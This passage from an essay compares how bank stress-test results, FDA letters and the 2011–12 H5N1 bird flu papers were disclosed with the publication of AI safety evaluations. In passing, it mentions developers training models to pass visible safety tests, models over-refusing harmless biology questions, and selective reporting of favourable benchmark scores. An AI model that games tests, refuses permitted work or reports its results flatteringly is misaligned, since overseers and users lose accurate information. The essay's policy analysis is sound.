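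The process stops early if disclosure itself lowers a bank's value enough. Suppose that publishing takes 25 points off each bank's value, because the bank has to pay lawyers and reveal something about its business. The banks with 90 and 70 still disclose. The bank with 50 would be left with 25, but investors value a silent bank at 30, so it keeps quiet. Investors now can't tell a mediocre bank from a terrible one. An AI developer might face a similar loss if its result revealed a training method.

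Silence also reveals less if the public doesn't know who took the test. Suppose publishing is free again and there are also ten untested banks, which investors expect to be worth 50 on average. The banks with 90, 70 and 50 disclose. The other two tested banks stay silent, and investors, who can't tell them from the untested ones, value all twelve at 45. That is 35 more than the worst bank is worth and 5 less than the untested banks are worth on average. The unpublished US review of AI models has the same weakness, because the public can't tell a developer with a bad review from one that never asked for a review.

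The drug studies show a pattern that fits this second failure. Lurie and colleagues found press releases for 50 of the 61 complete response letters, while Chahal and colleagues found announcements of only 16 of the 103 refuse-to-file letters. Investors often know roughly when to expect a final FDA decision, so a company would struggle to hide one. They may not know that it has submitted an application. The samples also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that public expectations caused the gap.

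Investors can't infer anything from a bank's silence about its rating, because even a bank with the best rating isn't allowed to advertise it. An AI evaluator's confidentiality agreement can make a developer's silence equally uninformative if it covers good and bad results alike. But if the developer alone can release results, it can publish the good ones and cite the agreement as its reason for withholding the rest.

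The argument also assumes that companies can prove their results and that the public notices what is missing. AI developers often choose their own benchmarks, so a developer with a bad score on one can publish a good score on another. Customers who don't know that the first test exists won't notice that its score is missing.

### When full disclosure does harm

Publishing every stress test result can damage the banking system even if the results are accurate. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) models a regulator that knows more about the banks than the market does. Banks in the model protect themselves by sharing risk with one another or with investors. They can only do this while nobody knows which bank will need help, just as nobody would insure a house that everyone knew was about to burn down. Economists call the loss of insurance caused by disclosure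 the Hirshleifer effect.

This simplified version uses invented numbers. Each bank needs $100 million in cash to survive and must sell its assets to raise it. If buyers can't tell some of the banks apart, they pay each one the average value of that group's assets.

| | Value of the three banks' assets | Publish nothing | Publish only the weakest bank | Publish everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | $140m, $110m, $65m | Each gets $105m, and all survive | Two survive | Two survive |
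| Bad times | $120m, $85m, $50m | Each gets $85m, and none survives | The other two get $102.5m each, and both survive | One survives |

In normal times, secrecy saves the weakest bank, and the stronger banks can afford to support it. In bad times, the average is too low to save any bank, so the regulator does best by identifying the weakest, which restores enough of buyers' confidence to save the other two. Publishing every result would cause the middle bank to fail too. An earlier version of Goldstein and Leitner's paper finds more generally that no disclosure is best in normal times and partial disclosure is best in bad times. The 2018 version also identifies conditions in which full disclosure is best.

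Regulators would have trouble following this advice, because they would have to judge the state of the economy correctly and might alarm people by changing the rule. If a supervisor published results only in a crisis, people would take the announcement that results were coming as a sign that a crisis had begun.

This argument for secrecy is much weaker in AI. Confidence can help a bank survive by letting it sell its assets and keep its depositors, but it can't repair an AI model's safeguards. A hospital that buys a model with a broken filter isn't protected by the better filters on other companies' models, even if it doesn't know that they're better.

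Public comparisons could still help attackers. If an institute ranked five hosted models by how easily testers broke their safeguards, attackers would probably concentrate on the weakest, much as depositors run from the weakest bank. The institute could reduce this risk by giving the weakest model's developer time to repair the safeguard before publishing the ranking.

Leitner and Williams analyse a separate question, whether regulators should show banks the models they use to project losses. A bank that knows the model can buy assets whose risk the model underestimates, so secrecy makes the test harder to game. But secrecy can deter banks from making worthwhile loans, because they can't tell whether a loan would cause them to fail the test. Similarly, an AI developer that can't see a safety test can't train its model to pass it, but may make the model refuse harmless questions about biology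 to be on the safe side.

### How markets reacted

Investors learned more from the bank-by-bank results of the American stress test of 2009 than they would have from a bare pass or fail. *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, by Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino (2014), examined share prices around the test and found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would need more capital, but not how much. Share prices fell further for banks whose shortfall was larger than investors had expected.

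*Evaluating the information in the Federal Reserve stress tests* (Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner, 2017) examined the Federal Reserve's later tests. When results came out, the tested banks' share prices moved more than usual and trading in their shares increased, especially for riskier and more indebted banks. The researchers found no sign that investors and analysts had stopped doing their own research because the government was doing it for them. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that an official verdict on an AI model would discourage independent testing.

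These studies show that the results gave investors new information, but not that publishing them made banks safer. A reassuring result can also be wrong. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. The US and British institutes tried to prevent such misplaced confidence by warning that their scores did not show whether Sonnet or o1 was safe.

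Stress test results are also easier to compare than AI evaluation results, because a supervisor applies the same hypothetical recession to every bank and measures the effect in money, while AI evaluators still change their tests between reports. AI customers also have no equivalent of a share price, which combines thousands of people's judgements within minutes, so a published verdict may have little effect unless large buyers or insurers take it into account.

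### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Scientists had to consider whether publishing two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus could help someone start a pandemic, a danger that drug letters and bank results don't pose. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands submitted one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted the other to *Nature*. Both papers described laboratory-altered versions of the virus that could spread through the air between mammals.

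The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel with only advisory power, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that could be used to cause harm. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the conclusions were valuable because scientists hadn't previously known whether the virus could adapt in this way. Health officials could use that knowledge to prepare even if they couldn't repeat the experiments.

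The board separated the bird flu papers' conclusions from their methods, as many AI evaluators separate a verdict from its methods. Releasing the conclusion alone still carried a risk, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because it revealed that the experiment was possible. The board accepted that risk because officials needed the warning.

In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought experts together and advised publishing both papers in full. Kawaoka and Fouchier presented more data at the meeting and then revised their papers. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March and reversed its advice. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. By 12 votes to 6, it recommended publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

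The majority reasoned that the clarified results no longer seemed to give anyone an immediate way to cause a catastrophe. New information suggested that the details could help health officials monitor the virus in birds and people. Members also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding something useful to public health and become less willing to cooperate.

The six dissenters had read the same papers and heard the same evidence, but thought that Fouchier's data would directly help someone misuse the research. They also doubted that health officials could use the details soon, because surveillance systems weren't good enough to spot such a virus in time. A split of this size among experts with full access suggests that reasonable AI evaluators will also disagree about how much a particular detail would help an attacker, so a rule that requires certainty either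 way would be useless.

The public couldn't fully check the decision, because the board had received unpublished data and a classified briefing. The board still published the vote, the majority's reasons and the minority's objections, without the sensitive details. None of the AI institutes' reports described above includes a comparable account of an internal disagreement about what to withhold.

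On 20 April, the US health secretary accepted the board's advice, and both papers appeared in full by the end of June. The board could reverse its advice because it had first recommended withholding the details. If the journals had published everything in December, nobody could have undone it later. But withholding the details also made researchers who could have used them wait several months.

### Why nobody could send the full text to the right people

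The board's first plan depended on having a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them. No such channel existed in December, and the government still hadn't set one up by March. The board called such a channel a "critical need" and mentioned complex questions, many of them legal, but didn't list them.

Freedom-of-information law was one likely obstacle to sharing the full text only with selected readers. If a US agency had held and distributed it, anyone could have requested a copy, and the agency would have needed an exemption to refuse. Classifying the papers might have solved this, but they would then have been of little use to health officials in Indonesia or Egypt without American security clearance. Fouchier's team in Rotterdam also already had the full text.

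Export controls created another problem. American rules generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish openly. If the researchers had agreed to restrict the details, they could have lost that exemption and needed a licence to send those details abroad. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reports that the Dutch government had been investigating whether it could use its own export controls to block publication of Fouchier's paper.

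Someone would also have had to decide who needed the details and who could be trusted with them. A short list would exclude useful laboratories, but with a long one the text would probably leak. If each recipient independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking the text, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 20 recipients (1 − 0.995^20) and about 63% with 200. Sharing the details with most of the world's influenza specialists might therefore have only delayed their publication.

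Without a secure channel for sharing the details, the board could either keep them from nearly everyone, including people who might use them to prevent an outbreak, or release them to everyone. The majority decided that the papers were safe enough to release, but warned that future research might not be. It urged the government to build a secure channel quickly, and said officials should look for such dangers early in a project rather than when a paper is ready for publication.

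Evaluators of hosted AI models have an easier problem than the bird flu researchers did. The developer needs the dangerous details most, and the evaluator can usually send them to that one company under an existing contract. Once the developer repairs the safeguard, the details also become much less useful to attackers. Nobody could repair the flu virus this way, so the bird flu details would have stayed dangerous for much longer.

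Open-weight models are closer to the bird flu case, because the people who need a warning are spread across many organisations and countries, and few of them have a contract with the evaluator. Most need only the verdict and advice on what to look for, which an evaluator can often send without describing the attack. But a company that sells synthetic DNA might need to know which orders a model had helped a tester design, and that could be the most dangerous part of the finding.

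Governments have built some restricted channels for AI results, such as CAISI's classified tests, but these work mainly within one country or state. The EU's arrangements for sharing confidential findings abroad cover regulators, and UK AISI is not a regulator. An official in Brussels with an urgent finding about a pathogen could therefore lack a clear legal way to send it to experts in London, even if the official knew which experts should see it.
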